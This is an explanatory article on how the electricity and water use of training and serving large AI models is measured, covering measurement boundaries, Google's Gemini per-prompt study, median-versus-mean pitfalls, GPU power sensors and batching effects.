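# Measuring the energy and water costs of training and serving large AI models

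## What uses energy and water in a large model, and the units for counting them

A large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters by running a very long calculation over text, images and other data, then run the finished model to answer requests. Both jobs take place in data centres, where computers turn electricity into heat and cooling systems often evaporate water to remove it.

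Estimates of how much electricity and water large AI models use vary widely. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared their own measurement with earlier estimates. The figures for a single chatbot reply ranged from 0.24 to nearly 7 watt-hours of electricity (a watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour) and from 0.25 to 50 millilitres of water. Models and machines differ, but the Google team attributed the spread for similar tasks to a lack of agreement on the measurement boundary, the list of equipment and activities that a figure includes.

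### From a prompt to heat

When someone sends a message to a chatbot, software splits the text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The tokens go to a server whose accelerators hold the model's parameters in memory. Accelerators are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). They process the whole prompt and then produce the reply one token at a time. Each new token needs another pass through the parameters, so a long reply uses more energy than a short one, and a model that writes pages of hidden reasoning before it answers uses even more. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that a reply takes roughly 100 trillion calculations.

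Besides accelerators, each server has an ordinary processor and memory chips. Switches connect it to other servers, and spare machines stay powered up in case traffic rises. A commercial server also handles many people's requests at once, because its chips can then fetch the parameters from memory once for the whole batch. No meter therefore measures the energy of "one response" directly, and the operator calculates it by dividing up the energy that many machines used over some period.

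Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat. The main source, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), is the resistance that current meets as billions of transistors switch on and off during computation. Moving data between a processor and a separate memory chip produces more heat, as does current that leaks through a chip even when it is computing nothing. A calculation stores no energy, so a GPU that draws 700 watts, the maximum for Nvidia's widely used H100, gives off about 700 watts of heat.

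AI servers pack chips very tightly, which concentrates their heat. A rack with 72 of Nvidia's more recent GPUs uses over 100 kilowatts, while other racks commonly use about 10, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air can cool a 10-kilowatt rack. Fans blow chilled air through the servers, and ducts or room air conditioners take the heat outside. Air cooling works poorly at 100 kilowatts, so operators pipe a liquid coolant through metal plates that absorb the heat close to the chips. The coolant passes its heat to a separate stream of water, which carries the heat outdoors.

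Liquid cooling of this kind need not use up any water, because the same liquid recirculates. Most of the loss comes at the last step, where the heat leaves the building. In a cooling tower, pumps spray water over large surfaces and part of it evaporates. Evaporating a litre removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so removing a kilowatt-hour by evaporation alone takes roughly a litre and a half. The minerals stay behind and form scale, which operators flush out with more water in a process called blowdown.

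A site can avoid the cooling tower by cooling with fans and refrigeration, or with outside air when the weather is cold enough. Refrigeration takes electricity, though. The Congressional Research Service repeats one vendor's figure that water-cooled systems may need as little as half the power of air-cooled ones. That is a seller's best case, but water cooling does use less power, so an operator can lower its water figure by using more electricity.

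### Power and energy

A watt measures how fast a machine uses energy, and a watt-hour measures how much it has used. In one experiment that the Congressional Research Service describes, a computer with eight advanced GPUs trained a large model for eight hours. The median draw was 7.92 kilowatts, which would come to 63 kilowatt-hours over that time. The recorded total was 62 because the draw was not perfectly steady.

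For whole sites, the units go up by factors of 1,000, from kilowatts to megawatts (MW), gigawatts (GW) and terawatts. Converting power into energy requires knowing the duration. A year has 8,760 hours, so a site that draws 1 GW all year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Poleg's chart in *Frontier training power draw* shows the largest training runs drawing over 100 MW. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 used 310 GWh. A run drawing 100 MW would take 3,100 hours, more than four months, to use that much energy.

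Announcements of new data centres usually state nameplate capacity, the most a facility could draw. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest operating site in November 2026, with capacity for about 1,037 MW of computing equipment. Its actual draw may be well below that. The International Energy Agency (IEA) notes that data centres fill up with servers gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first. The agency also describes repeated swings in the load of AI data centres, of more than half of the servers' rated power within a second.

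### Training and inference

Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters from data. Inference, or serving, runs the trained model to answer requests. Both are measured in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers. Training one of the most capable recent models takes around 10^26 FLOP on Ostrovsky's figures, about a trillion times the work of one reply. The developer does this final training run once per model, while the computation for replies adds up for as long as the model is in service. Companies also use many times as much computation on experiments, failed approaches and unreleased models as on the final run.

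A training run keeps its chips busy for weeks, while the load from inference rises and falls with user demand. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, uses a main scenario for 2030 in which training servers run at 80% utilisation, the share of computing capacity doing useful work, and inference servers at 20%. It also assumes that an idle server draws a fifth of its rated power. Raising the idle draw and the utilisation of inference servers to 30% increased the projection for all US data centres by more than 20%. The projection therefore depends heavily on two assumptions that hardly anyone outside the operating companies can check.

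### PUE, WUE and four kinds of water

Two ratios describe how much a building adds to the needs of its computers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water used on site per kilowatt-hour of computing energy. Take an imaginary site whose computers use 100 GWh in a year:

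- PUE: if the whole site uses 120 GWh, its PUE is 1.2.
- WUE: if cooling consumes 115 million litres, its WUE is 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, which is Google's reported average.
- Withdrawal is all the water a site takes in, here about 144 million litres.
- Consumption is the part that does not go back, mostly because it evaporates. Google consumes 80% of what it withdraws, and 80% of 144 million gives the 115 million above.
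- On-site water is the water the data centre itself uses, so both of those volumes are on-site.
- Off-site water is the water used to generate the site's electricity. Gas-fired power consumes about 0.6 litres per kilowatt-hour on the figure Epoch AI uses, and 120 GWh of it would add 72 million litres.

The off-site share of water use depends on the power plants and the cooling method. The Congressional Research Service cites an IEA estimate that a typical 100 MW data centre in the United States uses 60% of its water off site. A company that reports only on-site water can therefore leave out more than half of the total, even if its figure is accurate. Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres per prompt covers only on-site water.

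Cooling takes a smaller share of electricity at large AI sites than older rules of thumb suggest. The Congressional Research Service quotes an industry estimate that cooling could take 38% to 40% of a data centre's electricity, which would imply a PUE above 1.6. A small server room may have a PUE of 2, but Google reports 1.09 across its fleet, and Epoch AI assumes about 1.2 at peak for companies of that size. At 1.2, cooling and all other building overheads together take one-sixth of the power. Epoch AI attributes about 40% to the GPUs, which leaves over 40% for the other computing equipment (processors, memory, storage and network switches). An estimate that counts only the GPUs therefore leaves out more electricity for other computing equipment than for cooling. PUE also doesn't show the electricity wasted by idle servers, because they still count as computing equipment.

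### Who has the readings

Operators can measure nearly all of this. Google's study combined power readings from inside its servers with the company's own counts of prompts and idle machine time. Utilities meter the electricity and water they supply to each site, but those meters cannot separate training from inference, or AI from video streaming. They also miss electricity that a data centre generates with its own gas turbines. A letter from Senator Warren's office notes that local electricity utilities in the United States already report their yearly sales to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), a federal statistics agency. Those reports group customers into broad classes, so data centres are counted together with shops and offices.

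Academics, public agencies and journalists have to estimate. The Berkeley team starts from market researchers' data on server and chip shipments and models what each device uses in a year. Epoch AI studies satellite images and permits, and sometimes infers a site's power from the cooling equipment visible outside. It reckons that about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Even careful estimates can change when their inputs do. The Berkeley team slightly lowered its figures for past years, mainly because the reported GPU shipments for 2023 and 2024 had been revised down.

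AI companies decide how much data to release about their energy and water use. In June 2025, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours. He gave no method, so nobody can tell what the number includes. Google explained its method in detail but did not publish the number of prompts, which outsiders would need to calculate a total. Operators can therefore reject an outside estimate without publishing the measurement that would settle the question, which accounts for much of the dispute over AI's footprint.

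Most public figures are still estimates, and governments have had trouble getting the readings too. An EIA pilot in 2021 approached 50 facilities and got 9 responses. In 2024 the agency began a survey of cryptocurrency miners, then stopped and agreed in a court settlement to destroy the data it had collected. In March, EIA (2026) announced a new round of pilots, again voluntary, with 196 companies on its list. *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that on 27 November the agency proposed a yearly survey of every data centre of 1 MW or more, with about 1,400 filers. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026) describes a bill in Congress that would add fines of up to $1 million a day for operators that fail to report.

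### One scale, from a reply to all data centres

The table below gives four such estimates in the same unit. The figure for a reply applies to a 100-word message to a free chatbot. It includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, which is one reason it is higher than Google's 0.24 watt-hours. Agents that work through long tasks use far more energy. The training figure is for Grok 4, released in July 2025, whose training run was still the largest known to Epoch AI in mid-2026. The estimate is based on vague public statements from xAI and leaves out experiments and failed attempts.

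The campus figure is an upper limit, calculated as if New Carlisle ran at full capacity all year with a PUE of 1.2. The last row is a 2026 forecast by the market-research firm Gartner, taken from Joule Post's *How Much Energy Does an AI Data Center Use?* (2026). It covers everything data centres do, including email and streaming. The IEA's figure for 2025 was 485 TWh, and AI-focused data centres used about a third of that, according to Our World in Data.

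| What | Energy | In watt-hours | Same energy as | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reply from a free chatbot | 0.6 Wh | 6 × 10^-1 | 1 reply | Ostrovsky |
| One frontier training run (Grok 4) | 310 GWh | 3.1 × 10^11 | about 520 billion replies | Epoch AI |
| One large campus for a year (New Carlisle, at full capacity) | about 11 TWh | 1.1 × 10^13 | about 18 trillion replies | Calculated from Epoch AI |
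| All data centres worldwide in 2026 | 565 TWh | 5.7 × 10^14 | about 940 trillion replies | Gartner, in Joule Post |

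## Choosing what a measurement includes

Anyone measuring an AI model's energy use first has to choose a measurement boundary and a functional unit. The functional unit is what the energy figure is for, such as a token, a reply, a finished task or a year of service.

Bahi (2026) collected 134 published estimates of inference energy in *TokWatt* and recorded both choices for each. The 33 estimates for a short chat answer range from 0.032 to 3.3 watt-hours, even after Bahi converted them to a common boundary. Some of that spread reflects real differences between models, since the lowest value is for a small model with eight billion parameters. The five that describe the default model of ChatGPT or Gemini, or a typical large commercial service, range from 0.24 to 0.42 watt-hours. One of the five is Sam Altman's figure of 0.34. Nobody outside OpenAI knows its boundary, so the agreement is a little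 weaker than it looks.

### The functional unit

Most public figures are per reply, because people can picture a reply and companies can count prompts. But replies require very different amounts of computation. Bahi's central values are 0.34 watt-hours for a short answer, 2.9 for a chat about a long document and 4.7 for an answer with hidden reasoning. Measurements of open models vary even more. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) lists medians of 0.21 watt-hours per query for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 20.9 for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers.

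Energy per token removes the effect of length, which suits an engineer comparing two servers, but some tokens take more energy than others. One analyst's estimates in Bahi's database are 1,950 watt-hours for a million output tokens, 390 for a million new input tokens, and 39 for a million input tokens that the server has kept from an earlier step. A model can also use less energy per token than another model but more per answer, because it writes ten times as many tokens.

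For AI agents, the finished task is probably the most useful unit, since one instruction can trigger dozens of model calls. Bahi estimates that a coding agent uses 150 watt-hours per task, about as much as 440 short answers. This estimate is shaky because it relies on one analyst's own usage logs and on assumed energy per token. No provider has published a measurement for a leading commercial agent.

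### The layers of a boundary

Almost every estimate includes the active accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. In Bahi's database, 127 of the 132 estimates that give an energy value include them. The energy per reply still depends on how busy the chips are, because a chip that handles one request at a time spreads its power use over far fewer replies than one that handles many at once.

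The host processor and memory come next. Accelerators cannot run without them, so there is little reason to leave them out, and 112 of the estimates include them. Counting idle reserve machines is more contentious. The service depends on them, but one extra prompt does not usually cause an operator to add a machine. Only one estimate in the database, Google's, counts idle capacity in full, while 17 others approximate it or count part of it.

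The energy used for cooling and power conversion appears on the electricity bill, and an operator can include it by multiplying the computing equipment's energy use by the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE). Ninety-four estimates include this energy, and 11 use an approximation.

Estimates differ in how much network energy they include. Google's figure covers traffic between accelerators in the same computer. It omits outside networks, which the company does not control, and the data centre's own network, whose energy the team judged negligible. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, points out that Google published no number to support that judgement. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, add 10% for the network, based partly on Nvidia's specifications for a reference system. That is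 about as much as Google counts for all cooling and power conversion. They also assume, without measurements from any service, another 10% for redundant capacity and 8% for uneven demand. Together, the three allowances raise their estimate by a factor of 1.31.

A user's device can use more energy than producing the reply does. A laptop that draws 30 watts uses half a watt-hour in a minute of reading, twice Google's figure for producing the reply. But the laptop would often be on anyway, and Google excludes user devices because it has no control over them.

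There is a strong case for including training, since there would be no model to query without it. But each reply's share of training depends on how many replies the model will produce before its developer retires it, which nobody knows in advance. Manufacturing chips and servers raises a similar problem, because it has to be spread over the hardware's working life. None of the per-task estimates in Bahi's database includes manufacturing energy. Google includes manufacturing in its emissions figure but not in its energy figure.

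The layers to include in a figure depend on how it will be used. Someone deciding whether to send one more message needs to know how much energy that message would add, which excludes training and most of the idle reserve. A company reporting its whole footprint needs to count every layer once. If its per-reply figure already includes a share of training, multiplying that figure by the number of replies and then adding the training runs counts training twice.

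### How Google measured a Gemini prompt

Google's August 2025 study covers Gemini Apps, the company's chatbot for the public, and uses data from May of that year. Elsworth and colleagues worked out the energy per prompt in four steps:

1. They listed every language model behind the app, including the supporting models that route prompts and score or classify text.
2. They matched each model to its jobs, which are tagged computations in Google's systems, and each job to the machines that ran it.
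3. They read the power drawn at those machines' power supplies, separately for the accelerators and the host. They also logged how long each machine was assigned to the model and how much of that time it sat idle.
4. They divided the energy by the number of prompts over a day or longer. Over that period, prompts that were half finished at the start or end make no real difference.

The team then calculated each component for every machine and hour, and added them up. In these equations *P* is power and *t* is time:

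- Total energy = *P*(total) × *t*(total) × PUE
- Overhead = *P*(total) × *t*(total) × (PUE − 1)
- Idle energy = *P*(idle) × *t*(idle)
- Active energy = total − overhead − idle

Finally, they split the active energy between accelerators and host in proportion to the power each drew.

Suppose a machine draws an average of 2,000 watts over an hour, 1,400 for its accelerators and 600 for the host, at a site with a PUE of 1.09. For 12 minutes of that hour, it is idle and draws 1,000 watts. The total energy is 2,180 watt-hours, including 180 for overhead and 200 for idle time. The remaining 1,800 watt-hours are active use, 1,260 by the accelerators and 540 by the host. If the machine served 9,000 prompts in that hour, the total comes to about 0.24 watt-hours per prompt.

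These numbers match Google's published split, shown in the middle column below. Accelerators account for 58% of the energy, so an estimate that counts only them has to be multiplied by about 1.7 to cover the other three layers. *MIT Technology Review* had earlier doubled the accelerators' energy to cover the rest, which was a reasonable guess.

| Layer | All sites (Wh per prompt) | Most efficient sites (Wh per prompt) |
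|---|---|---|
| Active accelerators | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Host processor and memory | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Idle reserve machines | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Sum | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The right-hand column comes from a second calculation, in which the team imitated a typical benchmark by counting only the accelerators in the 10% of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt. This gave 0.10 watt-hours for the same product in the same month. Leaving out the other layers lowers the result by a factor of about 1.7, and choosing the best sites lowers it by another factor of 1.4, which together explain the 2.4-fold gap between 0.10 and 0.24.

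The factor of 1.4 is harder to correct for, because a list of equipment doesn't show how busy the sampled machines were. A reader who knows that a figure covers only accelerators can scale it up, but when Bahi tried this on the 0.10, the result was 0.17, still well short of 0.24. In *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, the company's own summary of the study, Vahdat and Dean (2025) call the narrow figure "an optimistic scenario at best".

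### The median and the mean

Google's 0.24 watt-hours is an unusual kind of median. The team calculated the average energy per prompt for each model and ranked the models from lowest to highest. They counted prompts up the ranking until they reached the middle one, and used the average for the model that served it as the day's median.

A few prompts use a great deal of energy, either because they are very long or because they go to models whose machines are mostly idle. The study avoids using the mean because these outliers change a lot over time and would pull it away from the energy use a typical user causes. That is a fair reason when describing a typical prompt, but anyone who wants a total needs the mean, because the total is the mean multiplied by the number of prompts.

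The two can be far apart. The table below describes an invented service that answers 100 prompts with three models.

| Model | Prompts | Average energy per prompt | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70 | 0.2 Wh | 14 Wh |
| Medium | 20 | 0.8 Wh | 16 Wh |
| Large, with long reasoning | 10 | 17 Wh | 170 Wh |
| All | 100 | 2.0 Wh | 200 Wh |

The small model handles the 50th prompt, so Google's method gives a median of 0.2 watt-hours, while the mean is 2.0. Multiplying the median by 100 prompts gives 20 watt-hours, but the service used 200. If the long requests doubled in length and energy, the total would rise to 370 watt-hours and the median would stay at 0.2.

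Averaging within each model also hides some variation. Suppose 63 of the small model's prompts used 0.1 watt-hours each and the other seven used 1.1 each. The model's average would still be 0.2, but most of its prompts would have used half that. So the published median can be too high for a typical prompt and, in the same month, far too low for estimating total energy use.

Google has not published the mean energy per Gemini prompt, so the gap between the mean and the median is unknown. Garland and Heneghan modelled a mixture of chat, document, coding and reasoning requests on large commercial models. Their median was 0.297 watt-hours, close to the companies' figures, and their mean was 0.797, or 2.7 times the median. The top 10% of requests used 58% of the energy, and the top 1% used 23%. They assumed this mixture of tasks, and a service with more agents or more simple chat would have a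 different ratio. If Gemini's prompts had the same ratio, their mean would be about 0.65 watt-hours.

Garland and Heneghan cite a *Washington Post* article that made this mistake by using the energy of a median query to conclude that 100 questions take about as much as heating a burrito. The error is larger for an institution, because software often makes further calls to the model that users never see. Garland and Heneghan estimate that multiplying a typical figure for energy per prompt by the number of visible prompts would understate an Australian university's energy use by a factor of about 3.4 today, and about 15 in their 2030 scenario with heavy use of agents.

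### The 33-fold fall

The study also reports that the energy of the median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. It does not give the starting value in its text, but *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 7.91 watt-hours. That higher starting value makes older estimates look more reasonable. In 2023 the researcher Alex de Vries estimated about 3 watt-hours for a ChatGPT request, which is less than half of Google's median a year later, although it looks far too high beside the 2025 median of 0.24.

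Google attributes a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier, which together come to about 32. Its list of causes includes:

- mixture-of-experts designs, which use only a small part of a model's parameters for each token;
- quantisation, which stores and processes numbers with fewer digits;
- speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together;
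- distillation, which uses a large model to train smaller ones such as Gemini Flash, whose requests can then run in bigger batches;
- chips that do more work per watt, and software that moves models between machines as demand changes.

The study does not report how much each contributed. Its method of calculating the median also complicates the comparison, because the figure can jump when the halfway prompt moves to another model. If the company in the invented example above had no small model the year before, it might have sent those 70 prompts to the medium one at 0.8 watt-hours each. The median would then have fallen by three-quarters, from 0.8 to 0.2 watt-hours, while total energy fell by about a sixth, from 242 to 200 watt-hours. The saving on simple prompts would be real, but the median would greatly exaggerate the saving for the whole service. Some of Google's 33-fold fall may have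 come about this way, and outsiders cannot tell how much without figures for each model.

### What critics say the study leaves out

The study covers only text prompts, but Mytton points out that people increasingly use AI to analyse files and to generate images and video. He adds that the study omits Google's other AI products, such as the AI summaries in Google Search, and never defines exactly what a prompt is. The study's stated goal is a measure that represents a typical user and stays comparable over time, which fits a text-only figure. It gives no separate reason for excluding images. Bahi's central values are 1.2 watt-hours for an image and 124 watt-hours for a short video clip, so the exclusion matters a good deal for anyone adding up AI's energy use.

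Elsworth and colleagues also leave training to future work, saying that they set out to study serving. This is legitimate for a measurement of serving, provided that nobody presents 0.24 watt-hours as the total energy use of a Gemini reply, including its share of training.

The objection that the water figure omits off-site water is stronger. The study reports consumption instead of withdrawal because evaporated water is no longer available locally, but it gives no comparable reason for leaving out off-site water. The "five drops" figure that Google derived from it has persisted anyway, and Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, was still correcting it in November.

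For emissions, the study uses market-based accounting, which credits Google for the clean electricity it contracts to buy. The authors say they follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the usual standard for company reports. Mytton finds this defensible for an average across a worldwide fleet but wants the location-based figure reported alongside it, because readers may otherwise suspect that the accounting hides emissions. The disputes over water and emissions don't affect the energy figure of 0.24 watt-hours, which Google calculated first and then multiplied by separate factors to estimate water use and emissions.

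The Decoder objected to Google's comparison of a prompt's energy use to nine seconds of television, arguing that almost nobody sends just one prompt and that the real impact comes from billions of them. Google acknowledges in the study that scale matters, but nobody outside the company can work out the total without the mean and the number of prompts. Mytton, who admires the study on the whole, asks for percentiles and per-token figures, which would at least show how much energy long requests use.

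### The figure in 2026, and OpenAI's

Google was still using the May 2025 measurement a year later. The April 2026 paper by Vahdat and colleagues repeats the 0.24 watt-hours and notes that no third party has verified the data and that the result does not predict future performance. In June, Brandt's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (2026) announced the company's yearly figures without a new one for prompts. *Google's Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*, The Heart of Tech's summary of the full report, mentions only the same 33-fold fall. Google's total electricity demand grew by 37% in 2025. A company can use less energy per prompt but more overall if it serves more prompts, handles longer ones or trains more models.

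OpenAI has released much less. In a June 2025 blog post, Altman said an average query uses 0.34 watt-hours, which he compared to what an oven uses "in a little over one second" (quoted in Adolf, 2026, *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*). He put water use at about 0.3 millilitres. He did not specify the measurement boundary, which models and requests the average covered, or whether "average" meant the mean.

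His number is plausible, since independent estimates for the same kind of service are close to it, but we can't tell from it whether ChatGPT uses more energy per query than Gemini. If 0.34 covers only accelerators, applying Google's ratio gives about 0.58 watt-hours for the full boundary. If it is a mean over the full boundary, it should be compared with Gemini's mean, which could well be higher than 0.34.

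## Measuring energy on hardware you control

Outsiders cannot repeat Google's or OpenAI's measurements, but anyone with suitable hardware can measure the energy use of an open-weight model, whose developer has released its parameters for download. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) reports such measurements for 86 model versions on six kinds of machine, from a single gaming graphics card to a server with eight H100 GPUs.

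### A metering procedure

Energy per token depends on the machine and its load as well as on the model, so a fair comparison of models has to hold the machine and load constant. The steps below combine Yang and Armour's method with that of *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Michigan.

1. Fix the model version, the type and number of chips, the precision (how many bits store each number) and the serving software, which schedules requests on the chips. Researchers often use the open-source program vLLM.
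2. Fix the set of prompts and a rule for how long the answers may be.
3. Send enough requests to fill the server, and let it warm up. Yang and Armour kept 1.5 times as many requests open as the server would process at once, so there was always a queue.
4. Measure only while the load is steady. Yang and Armour discarded the first 10% and the last 15% of each run, when the server was filling up or emptying.
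5. Add up the power over that window to get the energy, and divide it by the number of tokens the model wrote in the same window.
6. Multiply by the average length of an answer to get the energy per response, and state how the figure treats idle power.

Requests start and finish at different times, so many of them are only partly inside the window. Steps 5 and 6 avoid having to decide how much energy belongs to each one:

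Energy per response = (energy in window ÷ output tokens in window) × average output tokens per response

In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied this formula to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B on one Nvidia B200 GPU. In ordinary conversation, the model used 0.151 joules per token and wrote 627 tokens on average, or 95 joules (0.026 watt-hours, at 3,600 joules per watt-hour) per response. On hard science questions with reasoning switched on, it used 0.312 joules per token and wrote 7,035 tokens, or about 0.61 watt-hours per response, 23 times as much.

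The rule for answer length can change which model looks best. Forcing every answer to the same length is useful for comparing two chips, but it hides that some models write more than others. With an upper limit, a model that reasons at length may run out of tokens before it answers. When Yang and Armour reran four reasoning models on a mathematics competition with different limits, DeepSeek-V4-Flash came last at 32,000 tokens and first at the highest limit.

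The effect of precision on energy use also depends on load. Yang and Armour found that on full servers, storing parameters in 8 bits instead of 16 cut energy by about a quarter, with almost no change in test scores. But when Chung and colleagues limited the server to between 8 and 16 requests at a time, the 8-bit versions used more energy in all seven comparisons, by 13% to 56%. Converting between precisions takes extra work, so using 8 bits saves energy only when the chips are busy.

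### Instruments and their errors

| Instrument | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Power sensor on the GPU | The GPU and usually its memory | Updates slowly and leaves out the rest of the server |
| Zeus (software) | Mainly the GPU, by reading its sensor | Has the same errors as the sensor |
| CodeCarbon (software) | GPU, processor and memory | Depends on its settings and can miss parts of the machine |
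| Server power supplies or rack power units | The whole server or rack | Cannot separate one job from another |
| Wall meter | Everything plugged into it | Needs physical access, which cloud customers lack |

Most published measurements rely on the GPU's own sensor. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested these sensors on more than 70 Nvidia GPUs and checked about 20 of them against an external meter. Nvidia's documentation gave an accuracy of plus or minus 5 watts, but the error was usually proportional to the power drawn, at up to about 5%, which would be 35 watts on an H100 drawing 700 watts. Each sensor read consistently high or low by nearly the same proportion, so its readings could reliably show which of two programs used less power on the same GPU, but a small difference between two GPUs may come only from their sensors.

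Timing can cause larger errors. The sensor on Nvidia's A100 averages power over 25 milliseconds out of every 100 and misses the rest. Readings for one short program ranged from 80 to 200 watts. When Yang and colleagues ran a test load that rose and fell every 100 milliseconds, the standard deviation of the energy error reached 30%. They reduced it to below 5% by adding short pauses so that the sensor sampled different parts of the cycle. The H100's "instant" reading has the same gap, while its default reading averages power over the past second.

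*PowerSensor3* (2025) notes that Nvidia's sensors update only about ten times a second, so researchers have had to lengthen short tests by several orders of magnitude. A language model under steady load is easier to measure because, over several minutes, its power draw between readings is much like the draw recorded. Measuring a single short request with the same sensor could give a badly wrong answer.

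Sensors on different chips may also cover different parts. In Yang and Armour's tests, the reading for the RTX PRO 6000 workstation card included its memory, but the reading for Nvidia's GB10, a chip for small desktop computers, did not. On those readings, the GB10 appeared to use 39% less energy than the card. A reading for the GB10's whole package was 3% higher than the card's.

The software tools need checking too. *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023) compared several of them against power meters on three machines. CodeCarbon reported 80% to 102% of the metered energy, CarbonTracker 64% to 85%, and Eco2AI 50% to 68%. Some of the meters took only one reading during a test, and the tools have changed since, so these figures are more useful as a warning that the tools can under-report than as correction factors.

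CodeCarbon can also try to isolate the power used by one program. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) uses this setting on a server with eight H100s and notes that the results exclude the server's substantial idle power draw. Two researchers using CodeCarbon on the same server could therefore get quite different results, depending on whether they use this setting.

A wall meter is the simplest check on these measurements. *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (2025) describes using a plug-in meter costing less than €10 and a camera that photographs its display at the start and end of an experiment. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) used a calibrated laboratory meter on the four power supplies of an H100 server. Both kinds of meter count the energy used by the fans and lost in the power supplies, which GPU sensors miss.

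Some studies estimate a GPU's energy use by multiplying its maximum rated power by its running time instead of measuring it. Chung and colleagues showed in 2025 that this nearly always overestimates energy use, by a factor of 4.1 in the worst case. GPUs rarely draw their maximum power when generating text.

### Why writing costs more than reading

A model handles a request in two stages, called prefill and decode. In prefill it reads all the tokens of the prompt in parallel, but in decode it has to write the answer one token at a time (Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference*). Both stages need roughly the same arithmetic per token, but the chips fetch very different amounts of data from memory.

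A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 140 gigabytes. The chips can fetch the parameters once to read all 300 tokens of a prompt, but they have to fetch them 300 times to write a 300-token answer, which moves 42 terabytes. The chips keep drawing power while they write the answer, even though their arithmetic units spend much of that time waiting for data.

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *TokenPowerBench* that lengthening the prompt from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens roughly tripled the energy per token for Llama 3 70B. Benchmarks often divide the total energy, including the energy used to process the prompt, by the number of output tokens. Two studies that use prompts of different lengths can therefore report different energy per output token for the same model and server.

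Each token also takes more energy to generate as an answer gets longer. The model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache, which it reads each time it generates a new one. As the cache grows, the hardware has more data to fetch and less memory left for other requests. In Yang and Armour's longest runs, the last tokens took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy per token as the first 8,000 or so.

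### One request and 64 requests

Handling many requests together, or batching, avoids much of this waste, because each fetch of the parameters then serves every answer in the batch.

Yang and Armour measured the effect on their server with eight H100s. When running a 70-billion-parameter model one request at a time, the server drew 3.2 kilowatts and used 33 joules per token, which implies nearly 100 tokens a second. Across seven configurations, moving from one request to a full server raised throughput 11-fold on average but power only 1.5-fold. The table applies those averages to a batch of 64, so its right-hand column is illustrative rather than measured.

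| | 1 request | 64 requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| GPU power | 3,200 W | 4,800 W |
| Tokens per second, whole server | 100 | 1,100 |
| Tokens per second, each request | 100 | 17 |
| Energy per token | 32 J | 4.4 J |
| Time to write 300 tokens | 3 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Energy per 300-token response | 2.7 Wh | 0.36 Wh |

The server draws 50% more power but does 11 times the work, so each response takes about a seventh of the energy. However, each user waits nearly six times as long. At 17 tokens a second, the text still appears faster than most people read, but a programmer waiting for finished code might find it too slow.

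Energy per token also depends on how idle power is counted. Suppose the GPUs draw 800 watts when idle, and the server handles 64 requests at once for half the day and none for the other half. Most benchmarks measure total GPU power while the server is busy, which would give 4.4 joules per token. Subtracting the 800 watts from the busy period gives 3.6, the energy the work adds to a machine that would be on anyway. Including the energy used during the idle half of the day gives 5.1.

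Increasing the batch size brings diminishing energy savings. In Niu and colleagues' tests, raising it from 32 to 256 cut energy per token by about 25% for a 70-billion-parameter model, with smaller savings beyond that. Memory often limits batch size before the arithmetic units are fully busy. In the 2026 study, Chung and colleagues could run OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B on one H100 with at most 64 requests at a time. With two H100s they could run 2,048, and the lowest energy per token fell by 68%, despite the power drawn by the second chip.

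### Three public benchmarks

ML.ENERGY measures GPU energy on well-loaded servers and repeats the test at many batch sizes, so users can find the setting that uses the least energy at the speed they need. The January 2026 results cover 46 models and 1,858 configurations on H100 and B200 GPUs. Reasoning problems took about 1.3 watt-hours per response, 25 times as much as conversation, which took about 0.05. Generating one video took 7 to 322 watt-hours. At matched speeds, the newer B200 used less energy than the H100 in 63 of 72 language model comparisons, with a median saving of 35%.

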